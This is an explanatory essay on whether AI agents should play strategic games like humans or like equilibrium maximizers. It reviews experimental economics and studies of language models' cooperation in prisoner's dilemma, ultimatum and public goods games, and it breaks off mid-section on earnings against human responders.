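# Should AI agents play like humans or like equilibrium maximizers?

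## What does it mean to play like a human or to play the equilibrium?

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which what each party gets depends on what the others do, such as haggling over a price or deciding whether to do your share of a joint project. For decades economists have had people play simplified versions of these situations for real money, and compared their choices with the prediction for players who care only about their own earnings. People depart from that prediction often, and in fairly regular ways. They turn down money to punish a stingy offer, and many cooperate with strangers they will never meet again.

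AI agents, programs that choose and carry out actions for somebody, have begun to bargain, trade and share work with people and with each other. Their builders have to decide how they should behave. An agent could show the fairness and reciprocity (answering cooperation with cooperation and defection with punishment) that people show. Or it could seek the highest payoff for its principal (the person or firm it acts for), as equilibrium theory assumes. Builders are choosing among at least four options, and telling them apart takes some definitions.

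### Best responses and equilibria

A best response is the strategy that earns the most against a given strategy of the other players. In the notation of Wright and Leyton-Brown (2020), in *A Formal Separation Between Strategic and Nonstrategic Behavior*, player i's best responses are

BRᵢ(s₋ᵢ) = argmax over aᵢ of uᵢ(aᵢ, s₋ᵢ),

that is, the actions aᵢ that give i the highest expected utility uᵢ when everyone else plays s₋ᵢ. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which each is a best response to the rest, so that no player gains by changing only their own. Players may randomize, in which case every action they play with positive probability has to be a best response.

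A game can have many Nash equilibria, and some rest on threats that a player would not carry out. Suppose one player proposes a split of $10 and the other can refuse, which leaves both with nothing. If the responder's strategy is to refuse anything under $5 and the proposer offers $5, they are in a Nash equilibrium, because neither can do better by changing strategy alone. But a responder who cares only about money would not carry out that threat if offered $3. Subgame perfection rules out such threats by requiring the strategies to form a Nash equilibrium from every point at which the rest of the game could stand as a game of its own. You find this kind of equilibrium by backward induction, which means solving the last move first, then the move before it, and so on back to the start.

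Wright and Leyton-Brown cite a 1995 result by the game theorist Robert Aumann for games in which players move in turn and see all earlier moves. In these games, backward induction is the only behavior compatible with common knowledge of rationality, meaning that everyone is rational, everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. The equilibrium strategy therefore relies on an assumption about the partner that may be false when the partner is human.

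### Four games and what people do in them

The split of $10 is the **ultimatum game**. A proposer offers part of a fixed sum, and a responder either accepts the offer or rejects it, leaving both with nothing. If responders care only about money, they take any positive amount, so the subgame perfect offer is zero or the smallest coin. But Oosterbeek, Sloof and Van De Kuilen pooled 75 results from 37 papers and found that proposers offer 40 percent of the sum on average and responders reject 16 percent of offers. Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (1999), had earlier collected 875 offers from several countries. About 71 percent were between 40 and 50 percent of the sum, and fewer than 4 percent were below a fifth. Low offers were rare even at high stakes. In an Indonesian experiment with a sum worth three months' income, only 5 percent of the 37 offers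 were below a fifth.

In the **prisoner's dilemma**, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. *The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma* (Gächter, Lee and colleagues, 2024) includes a version in which each player gets 500 points if both cooperate and 200 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 600 and the cooperator gets 90. Defecting earns more whether the partner cooperates (600 against 500) or defects (200 against 90). Mutual defection is therefore the only equilibrium, though both players would prefer mutual cooperation. Games in which each player gains by not cooperating, but all do better if all cooperate, are called social dilemmas.

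Gächter and colleagues had people play eight versions of the game once each, with no feedback in between. Depending on the payoffs, students cooperated 28 to 49 percent of the time and online workers 40 to 60 percent. In a further sample of 1,609 workers, who each played a single version, the range was 47 to 64 percent. Cooperation rose most reliably with the gain from mutual cooperation over mutual defection, which should make no difference to anyone who only wants money. Most participants changed their choices with the payoffs. Among the students, 25 percent always defected and 8 percent always cooperated.

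These rates vary across experiments, though. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Zheng, Zhou and Wang, 2025) reports human data from an older experiment in which only 9 to 10 percent of choices in one-shot games were cooperative. The payoffs it lists (65 for mutual cooperation, 35 for mutual defection, 100 and 10 when only one defects) fall within the range that Gächter and colleagues covered on all three of their incentive measures, so stakes alone probably don't explain the gap. Experience with the game, the subject pool or the instructions might also matter. Anyone who wants an agent to cooperate "as much as people do" has to specify which people and under what conditions.

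In a repeated game, playing the equilibrium can mean cooperating. If the game may always continue, cooperation can be an equilibrium because a player who defects today can lose the other's cooperation tomorrow. But if both players know which round is the last, backward induction leads them to defect in that round, hence in the one before it, and so on. In the human data that Zheng and colleagues report, people cooperated 21 percent of the time in games of exactly four rounds and 38 percent of the time in open-ended games with the same expected length.

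The **public goods game** is a group social dilemma. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) describes the common design: four players get 20 tokens each per round, and every token put into a shared pot pays 0.4 tokens to each of the four. Contributing a token therefore costs the contributor 0.6 tokens but earns the group 1.6. If everyone contributes everything, each player ends with 32 tokens, and if nobody contributes, each keeps 20. A lone free rider among three full contributors ends with 44, while the others get 24. The equilibrium contribution is zero, but people start by contributing about half their tokens and then give less over the rounds.

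By the final period, the equilibrium describes most people rather well. Across a dozen experimental conditions with 1,042 participants, Fehr and Schmidt found that 73 percent gave nothing in that period. But in one experiment where players could spend some of their own money to fine each other after each round, roughly 80 percent contributed everything in the final period. The option to fine should make no difference to selfish players, since fining costs money and, in the last round, can't bring any back.

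The last game is the **trust game**. An investor sends some money to a trustee, the experimenter multiplies it (typically by three), and the trustee returns as much as he likes. A selfish trustee returns nothing, so an investor who expects this sends nothing. *Outcomes and expectations in dilemmas of trust* reports that experiments instead find intermediate levels of both trust and reciprocity, even when the two players will never interact again. The human baseline again depends on the experimental setup. Johnson and Mislin (2011), in *Trust games*, pooled 162 replications with more than 23,000 participants and found that the amount sent depends on details such as whether the experimenter pays everyone or only some people chosen at random, and whether the counterpart is simulated. Their earlier, smaller pooled analysis, *Cultures of Kindness*, attributed about 40 percent of the variance in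 trust, and 30 percent in trustworthiness, to the experimental protocol.

### A formula for fairness

Why would anyone refuse free money? Fehr and Schmidt's answer is that some people dislike unequal outcomes, and dislike them most when they are the ones behind. For two players they write

U = own − α·max(other − own, 0) − β·max(own − other, 0),

where "own" and "other" are the two money payoffs. The weight α measures how much it hurts to be behind, and β how much it hurts to be ahead. They assume that β is no larger than α and lies between 0 and 1. A player with β = 0.5, when ahead, is indifferent between keeping a dollar and handing it over. A player with α = 1, when behind, will pay a dollar to take two dollars off the other. This willingness to give up money to avoid an unequal outcome is called inequity aversion.

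The formula yields an exact threshold for the ultimatum game. Take a pie of 10 and an offer s below 5. If the responder accepts, she has s and the proposer has 10 − s, so she is behind by 10 − 2s and her utility is s − α(10 − 2s). If she rejects, both have zero and her utility is zero. She therefore accepts when s − α(10 − 2s) ≥ 0. Collecting the terms in s gives s(1 + 2α) ≥ 10α, so the smallest acceptable offer is

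s = 10α/(1 + 2α).

This threshold is zero in the selfish case, where α = 0. It rises to 3.33 when α = 1 and stays below 5 however large α becomes. An α of 1 is on the high side. Nunnari and Pozzi (2022), in *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates*, pooled 289 estimates from 40 articles and found a mean α of 0.467 and a mean β of 0.331. A responder with the mean α accepts any offer of about 2.41 or more.

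Such responders change what a selfish proposer should do. To match the ultimatum data, Fehr and Schmidt assume a population in which 30 percent have α = 0, 30 percent have 0.5, 30 percent have 1 and 10 percent have 4. The first two groups accept an offer of 2.50, which earns the proposer 0.6 × 7.50 = 4.50 on average. An offer of 3.33 is accepted by 90 percent and earns 6.00 on average, while 4.44 is accepted by everyone but earns only 5.56. So even a selfish proposer does best by offering a third of the pie. The population is a rough guess, fitted by hand, but the same reasoning would apply with a better estimate.

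The same preferences can also produce behavior that looks entirely selfish. In Fehr and Schmidt's assumed population, 40 percent have a β of 0.6 and are happy to contribute to a typical public good (four players, a return of 0.5 per token) if the others do. But a single member who won't contribute makes zero the only equilibrium, because the others would hate being behind that person. Only about 3 percent of groups (0.4⁴) consist entirely of people willing to contribute if the others do. So when 73 percent of players give nothing in the last round, that doesn't mean 73 percent are selfish. The dislike of being behind also explains why punishment works. People who feel it will pay to reduce a free rider's earnings, and selfish players contribute to avoid the fine.

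The formula is a simplification and fits some behavior poorly. With Nunnari and Pozzi's average weights, a player in the prisoner's dilemma above who is sure her partner will cooperate prefers to cooperate too, because exploiting him is worth 600 − 0.331 × 510, or about 431, against 500 for mutual cooperation. But she would need to be about 84 percent sure, because being the only cooperator is so bad for her. Actual cooperation in that version ran between 49 and 61 percent. Some of the cooperators must have been unusually averse to being ahead, too optimistic about their partners, or moved by something the formula omits. For instance, it has no explicit term for intentions, although Fehr and Schmidt acknowledge that people care whether a low offer was meant unkindly. Fehr and Charness (2024), in *Social Preferences*, review reciprocity and guilt aversion alongside preferences over who gets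 how much.

### A formula for mistakes

People also err, and they err more when errors lose them little. The standard model is the logit quantal response, in which a player picks action a with probability exp(λ·u(a)) / Σ exp(λ·u(a′)), where u(a) is the action's expected utility and the sum runs over all available actions a′. The parameter λ measures precision. At λ = 0 the player picks at random, and as λ grows the choice approaches a strict best response. For example, a selfish responder with λ = 1 who can accept 1 or reject and get 0 accepts with probability e/(e + 1), or 73 percent. If offered 3, she accepts 95 percent of the time. In a quantal response equilibrium, every player responds in this noisy way to the equally noisy play of the others.

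This responder has no sense of fairness, yet rejects low offers more often than high ones, just as an inequity-averse responder would. A bigger pie helps to separate the two accounts. If we multiply all the sums by ten and hold λ fixed, the noisy selfish player rejects an offer of a tenth of the pie only about once in 22,000 times, whereas the linear fairness formula gives the same percentage cutoff as before. Oosterbeek and colleagues found a pattern between these two predictions, with rejections rarer for larger pies. Fehr and Schmidt note that responders still frequently reject low offers at rather high stakes. People seem both to care about fairness and to make random errors.

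### Four kinds of agent behind the two options

"Play the equilibrium" can describe two different machines. An *equilibrium player* works out its part of a Nash equilibrium on material payoffs and plays it whoever the partner is. A *payoff maximizer* picks whatever it expects to earn it the most, given what it believes this particular partner will do. "Play like a human" splits as well. A *human imitator* reproduces the choices people make, mistakes included. An *agent with social preferences* reasons well but gives weight to other players' outcomes or to fairness. In a one-shot ultimatum game over 10 they behave like this:

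| Kind of agent | What it counts as a gain | Offer it makes to a person | Smallest offer it accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium player | Its own money | 0, or the smallest coin | Any positive amount |
| Payoff maximizer | Its own money | 3.33, if people are as Fehr and Schmidt assume | Any positive amount |
| Human imitator | Nothing of its own; it copies choices | About 4 on average, with a spread | Varies, as it does among people |
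| Agent with social preferences (α = 1, β = 0.6) | Its own money, less a penalty for inequality | 5 | 3.33 |

The first two agents have the same goal but make very different offers. The equilibrium player reasons correctly, but from a false assumption about its partner rather than a belief based on evidence. The two act alike in other games, such as a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, where both defect because defection earns more whatever the partner does. They differ again in the trust game, where the money the investor sends is tripled. As the investor, a payoff maximizer sends money whenever it expects more than a third of the tripled sum to come back, while an equilibrium player sends nothing.

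A payoff maximizer can also look like a fair agent. Fehr and Schmidt point out that in a sequential prisoner's dilemma, a purely selfish first mover has reason to cooperate if the second mover reciprocates cooperation. Over many rounds, the same agent may reciprocate for as long as doing so raises its payoff. It would act like an agent with social preferences until the final move, when it would defect.

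The agents in the table differ in two separate ways, in what they want and in how well they reason. Economists have long varied these one at a time. Fehr and Schmidt change what players want and keep them fully rational. They contrast this with learning models, which keep players selfish and relax their rationality. An agent that cares about fairness can reason perfectly. For example, a responder with α = 1 who refuses 2 out of 10 is maximizing her utility, because accepting would give her 2 − 6 = −4 and refusing gives her 0. Selfish agents can also reason badly, as a guessing game that Teo uses suggests. Players pick a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. Fairness hardly matters in this game and the equilibrium is zero, yet first guesses cluster near 37, as if most people thought only one or two steps ahead.

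The word "rational" tends to blur the two questions. *(Ir)rationality in AI* (Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, 2023) surveys how AI researchers use the word and finds no unified definition. Some call a decision rational when it is closest to what a person would decide, others when it has the best outcome. The paper also advises against building agents that assume others are perfectly rational. That advice counts against the equilibrium player, but it doesn't settle what an agent's goal should be, since a payoff maximizer can follow it as easily as a fair agent can.

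Supporters of human-like play argue that people reject unfair terms and stop cooperating with those who exploit them, so an agent that shares their norms closes deals that an agent without those norms would lose. They add that people find such an agent easier to understand and trust. Supporters of equilibrium play argue that an agent owes its principal the best result it can get, and that a strategy worked out in advance limits its exploitability, which is how far an opponent that best responds to it can push its payoff below its guaranteed value. They add that copying people means copying their mistakes, and that people may not return an agent's generosity anyway, because they cooperate less when they know their partner is a machine (the machine penalty).

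## How do today's language models play?

Many of the agents that now bargain or trade for people run on language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Early models tended to play more generously than people do. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (Teo, 2026) lists fifteen studies that compare models with people. In one, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 cooperated in 65 percent of one-shot prisoner's dilemmas, while people cooperated in 37 percent. In another, the results of ultimatum games between model agents moved closer to the theoretical solution and further from human results as the agents' reasoning ability rose.

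If that trend is general, builders may not have much choice about how their models play. Models would pick up generosity in training and lose it as they learned to reason, so better models would play closer to the equilibrium whether or not anyone wanted them to. Researchers can test this with reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering.

### Reasoning and selfishness in the 2025 experiments

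Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, first tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, varying only how long it reasoned. The model played a one-shot public goods game with four players, who each start with 100 points and either keep or contribute them. The experimenters double all contributions and split them evenly among the players, so a contributor gets back 50 of her own 100 points. GPT-4o contributed in 96 percent of trials when it answered straight away, but in only 33 percent when it had to write out 15 steps of reasoning first. Five or six steps were enough to produce most of the drop. When the researchers instead asked GPT-4o to reflect on its first answer and respond again, cooperation fell by 58 percent.

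They then compared three pairs of models, each with an ordinary model and a reasoning model from the same developer, and ran 100 trials per game. They also added the dictator game, which is like the ultimatum game except that the second player can't refuse the first player's division of 100 points.

| Ordinary model → reasoning model | Cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma | Contributed to the public good | Average share given away as dictator |
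|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 95% → 16% | 96% → 20% | 50% → 42% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 96% → 3% | 100% → 2% | 47% → 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 3% → 0% | 23% → 0% | 49% → 28% |

The reasoning model gave less in every comparison. But DeepSeek-V3 almost always defected in the prisoner's dilemma without any special training in reasoning, and the dictator results are far from equilibrium. A dictator who cares only about points would give nothing, but o1 gave nothing in only 16 percent of trials and gave 42 points on average.

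Results from the punishment games are also mixed. In one game, the model sees a player take points from somebody else and can give up 6 points to remove 30 from the taker. A player who only wants points would never do this, but GPT-4o did in 98 percent of trials and o1 in 59 percent. As ultimatum responders, however, both models accepted very low offers. The least GPT-4o would accept averaged 10 points out of 100, and the least o1 would accept averaged 7, a difference that may be due to chance. The average inequity aversion that Nunnari and Pozzi estimated for people implies a minimum of about 24. So GPT-4o shared very readily but accepted very little for itself. DeepSeek-R1 punished more than DeepSeek-V3 in two of the three punishment games, contrary to the pattern in the other pairs.

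Li and Shirado also had GPT-4o and o1 play ten rounds of the public goods game in groups of four. Groups of only GPT-4o earned 3,932 points on average, close to the 4,000 that full contribution would create, while groups of only o1 earned 740. In groups with two of each, GPT-4o started at 95 percent cooperation and o1 at 20 percent, and overall cooperation settled below 50 percent. o1 earned more than its GPT-4o partners in these groups, but everyone earned less as the number of o1 players went up. o1 also cooperated more with GPT-4o than with copies of itself, whereas an equilibrium player, as defined earlier, would ignore who its partners are.

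The one reasoning trace that Li and Shirado describe comes from GPT-4o. The model clarified the objective, worked out what follows from cooperating and then from defecting, compared the two, and finally considered uncertainty and ensured self-interest. The prompt listed the options and payoffs and described everything else as uncertain, including which strategies are preferable. It didn't mention self-interest, so at least in this trace, GPT-4o supplied the selfish goal itself, perhaps because points are the only thing in the prompt that looks like an objective.

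Another public goods experiment from 2025 had a similar result. Agents had the usual 20 tokens each, and every contributed token was worth 1.6 to the group. Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta without reasoning training, contributed about 18.7 tokens on average, and OpenAI's o1-mini contributed about 5.4. Before each round, the agents also chose between a group without sanctions and a group whose members could pay to fine or reward each other. Llama-3.3-70B chose the group with sanctions up to 99 percent of the time, and o1-mini chose it 28 percent of the time.

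In its reasoning trace, one o1-mini agent that had been cooperating noted that the others usually gave around 10 tokens, and concluded that giving nothing would maximize its own payoff. Llama-3.3-70B wrote about raising the project's earnings and about looking like a contributor whom others would want to reward. The experimenters had GPT-4o classify all the stated reasons. Reasoning models appealed to the equilibrium and to free-riding more often than ordinary models, which made more cooperative arguments. However, a stated reason may not be what caused the choice, and Llama-3.3-70B and o1-mini differ in developer as well as in amount of reasoning. The fall in GPT-4o's cooperation with longer reasoning is better evidence of reasoning's effect, because the model stays the same.

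In 2025, a model's results could still vary widely between games. Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Strategic Reasoning Evaluation through Behavioral Game Theory*, had 22 models play 13 one-shot games 30 times each, and estimated from the choices how many steps of strategic thinking each model took on average. o1-preview had the highest score in the basic competitive game, 4.7. In the basic mixed-motive game, the class that includes the prisoner's dilemma, it scored 0.14, far below GPT-4o (1.7) and o3-mini (3.4). The low score is hard to interpret because the estimate assumes that players care only about their own payoff. Under that assumption, deeper thinking in a prisoner's dilemma can only lead to more defection, so a model that cooperates on purpose gets the same low score as one that chooses at random. Asking ordinary models to reason step by step raised some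 scores and lowered others.

### Newer models went in different directions

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) provides the broadest evidence from 2026, testing 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. The prompt stated the number of rounds in advance, usually ten, and the options had neutral names such as J and F. The models had fairly similar scores in games of coordination and strategic depth, but their cooperation rates in the cooperation games ranged from 1.5 percent (OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano) to 71.5 percent (Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6). A model's developer predicted its cooperation better than its size, generation or reasoning ability did.

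Newer and larger models do not consistently cooperate less. Among OpenAI's small models, cooperation fell from 50.3 percent for GPT-4o Mini to 38.5 percent for GPT-4.1 Mini and 6.3 percent for GPT-5 Mini, but the larger and newer GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4 percent of the time. Among Google's models, cooperation rose from 8.3 percent for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 28.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 56.8 percent for Gemini 3 Flash. Anthropic's larger models (Sonnet and Opus, versions 4.5 and 4.6) all cooperated between 69.0 and 71.5 percent of the time, about 30 points more than the smaller Haiku 4.5.

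Affonso tested two of the small models with and without extended thinking and found almost no difference in cooperation. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39.3 percent of the time in one mode and 39.8 percent in the other. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5 percent of the time without thinking and 26.5 percent with it. This is probably the most direct evidence against the premise, because Li and Shirado had seen cooperation fall from 96 to 3 percent between two Gemini models of the previous generation.

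The rates for small and large models aren't strictly comparable. Sixteen models, most of them small, played each other as well as simple fixed programs. The nine larger ones played only the fixed programs, and only once per combination of game and program. A model that reciprocates will cooperate more if it meets more cooperative opponents, so part of the 48-fold gap could come from the matchups. How the models react to an opponent's last move is a better guide:

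| Model | Cooperates after the opponent cooperated | Cooperates after the opponent defected | Cooperates in the tenth and last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% | 56.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.5% | 2.8% | 0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% | Below 2.7% |

GPT-5 Nano defects whatever its opponent does. Claude Opus 4.6 plays something close to tit-for-tat, the strategy of cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move. It cooperated 57 percent of the time in the last round, when defection can't bring retaliation, while people typically cooperate 10 to 20 percent of the time. Its cooperation rate started at nearly 100 percent, and some of the decline may be retaliation against programs that defect. Affonso suggests that the model treats cooperation as valuable in itself, but concedes that it might not be applying backward induction.

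### Cooperation can be the equilibrium

Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine and never in round ten. That breaks with backward induction, but it can be the most profitable way to play against a partner who reciprocates. In Affonso's standard prisoner's dilemma, both players get 3 points for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator 0. Against an opponent who plays tit-for-tat for ten rounds:

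- defecting throughout earns 5 + 9 × 1 = 14 points;
- cooperating throughout earns 10 × 3 = 30 points;
- cooperating for nine rounds and then defecting earns 9 × 3 + 5 = 32 points, the most possible.

A payoff maximizer that expects reciprocity will play much as Gemini 3 Pro did, and such play can even be an equilibrium. Affonso compares the pattern to a well-known result in game theory, in which selfish players build a reputation for cooperating and exploit it at the end.

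In open-ended games, where cooperation can be an equilibrium even between selfish players, the payoffs determine how likely another round has to be. Suppose that after each round there is a probability δ of another one, and that both players cooperate until somebody defects, after which they defect forever. A player who keeps cooperating expects 3/(1 − δ) points in total. One who defects now gets 5 points at once and then 1 point in every later round, which comes to 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good when

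3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, or δ ≥ 1/2. If the probability of another round is at least 1/2, neither player gains by defecting.

The same calculation applies to the repeated game of Li and Shirado, where a player gets 200 points per round if everyone contributes, 250 if she alone keeps her points, and 100 if nobody contributes. Full contribution is an equilibrium if δ is at least 1/3. The prompt described future interactions only as uncertain, and after each round the models learned that they would play again with the same group. Selfish players could well have sustained full contribution under these conditions. The contribution rate in groups of o1 stayed at around 20 percent, so their low earnings might reflect poor strategic reasoning as much as selfishness.

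*Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (Kang, 2026) proves that a certain kind of agent ends up near an equilibrium in repeated games. The agent holds beliefs about its opponent's strategy and updates them by Bayes' rule as it watches the opponent play. It picks one hypothesis at random, with likelier hypotheses picked more often, and responds as if that hypothesis were true, rather than computing an exact best response to all its beliefs. Kang argues that this is a more realistic description of language models, whose answers are also partly random. As evidence accumulates, the agent predicts actual play better and its responses get close to best responses. Once this holds for every player, play is close to a Nash equilibrium.

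The guarantee holds only if the game goes on forever and the agents' initial beliefs give some weight to what the opponent really does, and it excludes certain games, such as rock-paper-scissors. An agent might well meet these conditions and still be far from equilibrium after ten rounds. It is also uncertain whether real models meet the conditions, and Kang cites experiments in which models' decisions didn't match the probabilities they had stated.

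Which equilibrium an agent reaches also depends on how far ahead it looks. If it predicts only the next move and responds to that, it converges on an equilibrium of the single round, which in the prisoner's dilemma is mutual defection. If it compares plans for the rest of the game, it can also reach the cooperative equilibria. Kang reports that simulations with Qwen 3.5-27B, an open model from Alibaba, fit these predictions in five repeated games. So even if models approach equilibrium, the theorem doesn't establish whether they will cooperate. The cooperative equilibrium also isn't always the one outsiders would want, since for competing sellers it can mean keeping prices high.

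### Recognizing the game or working it out

Textbooks and websites often discuss the prisoner's dilemma, and language models are trained on such text. A model may therefore be responding to a familiar story rather than to the payoffs it is given.

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, tested this on four older open models, which played 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against copies of themselves. When they had to answer directly, Llama-3-70B, Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen2.5-72B cooperated in every round of every run. The much smaller Llama-3-8B nearly always defected. The researchers measured how far play was from the one-round equilibrium, on a scale from 0 (both players always defect) to 2 (both always cooperate):

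| Model | Direct answer | Step-by-step reasoning | Private scratchpad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.43 |
| Llama-3-70B | 2.00 | 0.00 | 0.93 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 2.00 | 0.44 | 0.84 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 2.00 | 0.29 | 1.34 |

Reasoning moved all three larger models toward defection, which supports the premise. But the size of the effect depended on the reasoning format, and for the two Qwen models it also varied a lot from run to run. Even when they answered directly, the larger models didn't cooperate unconditionally, and each soon switched to defecting when paired with Llama-3-8B.

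Removing the sentence in the prompt that named mutual defection as the equilibrium made little difference. But when the researchers replaced the words Cooperate and Defect with Circle and Square, the three larger models cooperated in only 36 to 52 percent of rounds, down from at least 89 percent under every earlier wording. Llama-3-8B's play also depended on presentation. It cooperated 2 percent of the time in the named game, but about half the time when the same payoffs were presented as a neutral task that kept the original action words.

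Lekeas and Stamatopoulos also looked inside Llama-3-8B. The model processes its input through 32 layers, and researchers can estimate what it would answer if it stopped at any layer. Through the first 24 layers, the estimate favored defecting. The probability of cooperating then rose to 95 percent, before the last layer brought it down to 39 percent. The researchers could set that probability anywhere from 0 to about 93 percent by fixing a single component of the model's internal state at one layer. The late rise in cooperation disappeared when the choices were labeled Circle and Square, so the original labels seem to trigger it.

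The source of the surge is less clear. Li and Shirado suggested that models cooperate spontaneously because developers train them on human feedback that rewards prosocial answers. But Lekeas and Stamatopoulos found that the override was already present before instruction tuning, when developers turn a raw text predictor into an assistant. Later training changed its strength. These findings about the network's internals come mainly from one small model and may not hold for much larger ones.

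Removing the familiar words did not make the models competent equilibrium players. In 48 randomly generated games with neutral labels, play came within 0.1 of an equilibrium in 42 percent of games for Qwen2.5-72B, 17 percent for Qwen2.5-32B, 8 percent for Llama-3-8B and none for Llama-3-70B. In the six random games that were social dilemmas, the three larger models cooperated between 0 and 39 percent of the time. So the same models neither cooperated consistently nor showed much skill at finding equilibria.

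Nie, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models*, tested skill alone by using zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Players can't benefit from cooperating in these games, so a bad answer can't be a sign of kindness. Qwen3.5-9B did well on famous games, but when given anonymous tables of random payoffs, it came close to an equilibrium in 34 percent of games with two actions per player, 18 percent with three and 2 percent with five, even though the researchers counted the best of four attempts. Choosing the action with the best worst case would have succeeded in 72 percent of the two-action games. Showing the model three solved examples lowered its success rate in the two-action games to 10 percent.

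The researchers call this regime semantic lookup, in which the model retrieves the answer associated with the game's name. Training the model on solved games with two and three actions produced a second regime, approximate computation. Its success on five-action games, which it had never seen in training, rose from 2 to 61 percent. In a third regime, at around twelve actions, even the trained models broke down, seemingly because they had trouble handling large tables as well as harder strategy. Developers can therefore train a small model to play equilibrium strategies, but Qwen3.5-9B didn't learn to do this from its general training.

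### What the prompt asks for

Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026), in *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, tested ten models as proposers. They reused the instructions of an earlier experiment in Indian villages, with sums from 20 to 20,000 rupees, and added a stake of 200,000. Those instructions explain the equilibrium reasoning and advise proposers to offer as little as possible. The original experimenters wanted low offers, and the villagers offered 19 percent on average, about half the usual human figure. The prompt for the models also told them to answer as if they were human, which conflicted with the advice to offer as little as possible.

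Average offers ranged from 45 percent of the sum for GPT-5.1 to 2 percent for Gemini 1.5 Pro. The other averages were 38 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 37 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 34 for GPT-4o, 28 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 23 for GPT-4, 20 for Claude Opus 4.1, 6 for Kimi K1.5 and 4 for DeepSeek-R1.

Polachek and colleagues call a model strategic if it offers more in the ultimatum game than in the dictator game, where the partner can't refuse the offer. Five of the ten models did: GPT-3.5 Turbo (except at the highest stake), GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1. The other five offered more in the dictator game, which makes little sense for a payoff maximizer and isn't what inequity aversion predicts. One of these five, Gemini 1.5 Pro, made the lowest ultimatum offers of all ten models, so an offer close to the equilibrium doesn't prove that a model worked out the equilibrium.

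DeepSeek-R1 looks most like the equilibrium player. Its most common ultimatum offer was 1 rupee, and as dictator it nearly always gave nothing. But in one trace with 20 rupees at stake, it first worked out that 1 rupee should be enough, then recalled studies in which people reject low offers, and considered offers of 4, 5 and 6. A payoff maximizer would reason this way about a human partner, although R1's average offer of 4 percent suggests that it usually settled on the textbook answer.

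The same model gave away 28 percent as a dictator in Li and Shirado's experiment, where the prompt didn't advise it to keep as much as possible. Other models change just as much between experiments. Gemini 2.0 Flash cooperated in 96 percent of Li and Shirado's prisoner's dilemmas, which lasted a single round and described one option as giving points to a partner. It cooperated 8.3 percent of the time in Affonso's cooperation games, which had ten announced rounds and lettered options. Llama-3.3-70B contributed almost everything in the public goods experiment with fines and rewards, but in Affonso's games it cooperated only 14 percent of the time after its opponent had cooperated and 22 percent after its opponent had defected.

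These experiments differ in several ways, so it's hard to say how much each difference contributes. The number of rounds changes the equilibrium. The wording can present a choice as a gift or as a bare number, and it can make the game easier or harder to recognize. Some prompts spell out how to maximize earnings, while others leave the goal open, so the model has to infer what the user wants. Affonso planned to vary the stated goal but did not do so at scale. An explicit instruction to earn as much as possible might considerably shrink the differences between developers.

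### How far the premise holds

In well-known social dilemmas, making an ordinary model from 2024 reason before answering often made it defect more, as the premise suggests. GPT-4o and the larger Llama and Qwen models all showed this when only the instructions on how to answer changed. But the premise is a poor guide to how models are changing. Google's models became more cooperative over the same generations in which OpenAI's small models became less so, and extended thinking hardly affected the two newer models that Affonso tested both with and without it.

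Of the models in these experiments, GPT-5 Nano, a small model, came closest to an equilibrium player in social dilemmas. The newest large models tested, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, did not play that way. GPT-5.4 cooperated about half the time. Claude Opus 4.6 reciprocated and often kept cooperating to the end. Gemini 3.1 Pro usually returned cooperation but always defected in the last round, as a payoff maximizer would. Each played only one trial per game and opponent, against simple programs rather than people, so the exact rates could easily shift. But the models differ enough that a builder can't rely on a general claim about how language models play. Anyone deploying an agent would have to test that version with the prompt it will run on, and test again after every upgrade.

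## Does equilibrium play earn the most against people?

An equilibrium strategy is a best response only if the partner plays the other half of the same equilibrium. People often play something else, and then an agent can usually earn more by responding to what they actually do.

The example below uses illustrative rates at which people accept offers from a proposer who splits 10 in the ultimatum game. Like real responders, these people often refuse low offers and almost never refuse an even split.

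| Offer | Share of people who accept | Proposer's share if they accept | Proposer's average earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 9 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 30% | 8 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 60% | 7 | 4.2 |
| 4 | 90% | 6 | 5.4 |
| 5 | 100% | 5 | 5.0 |

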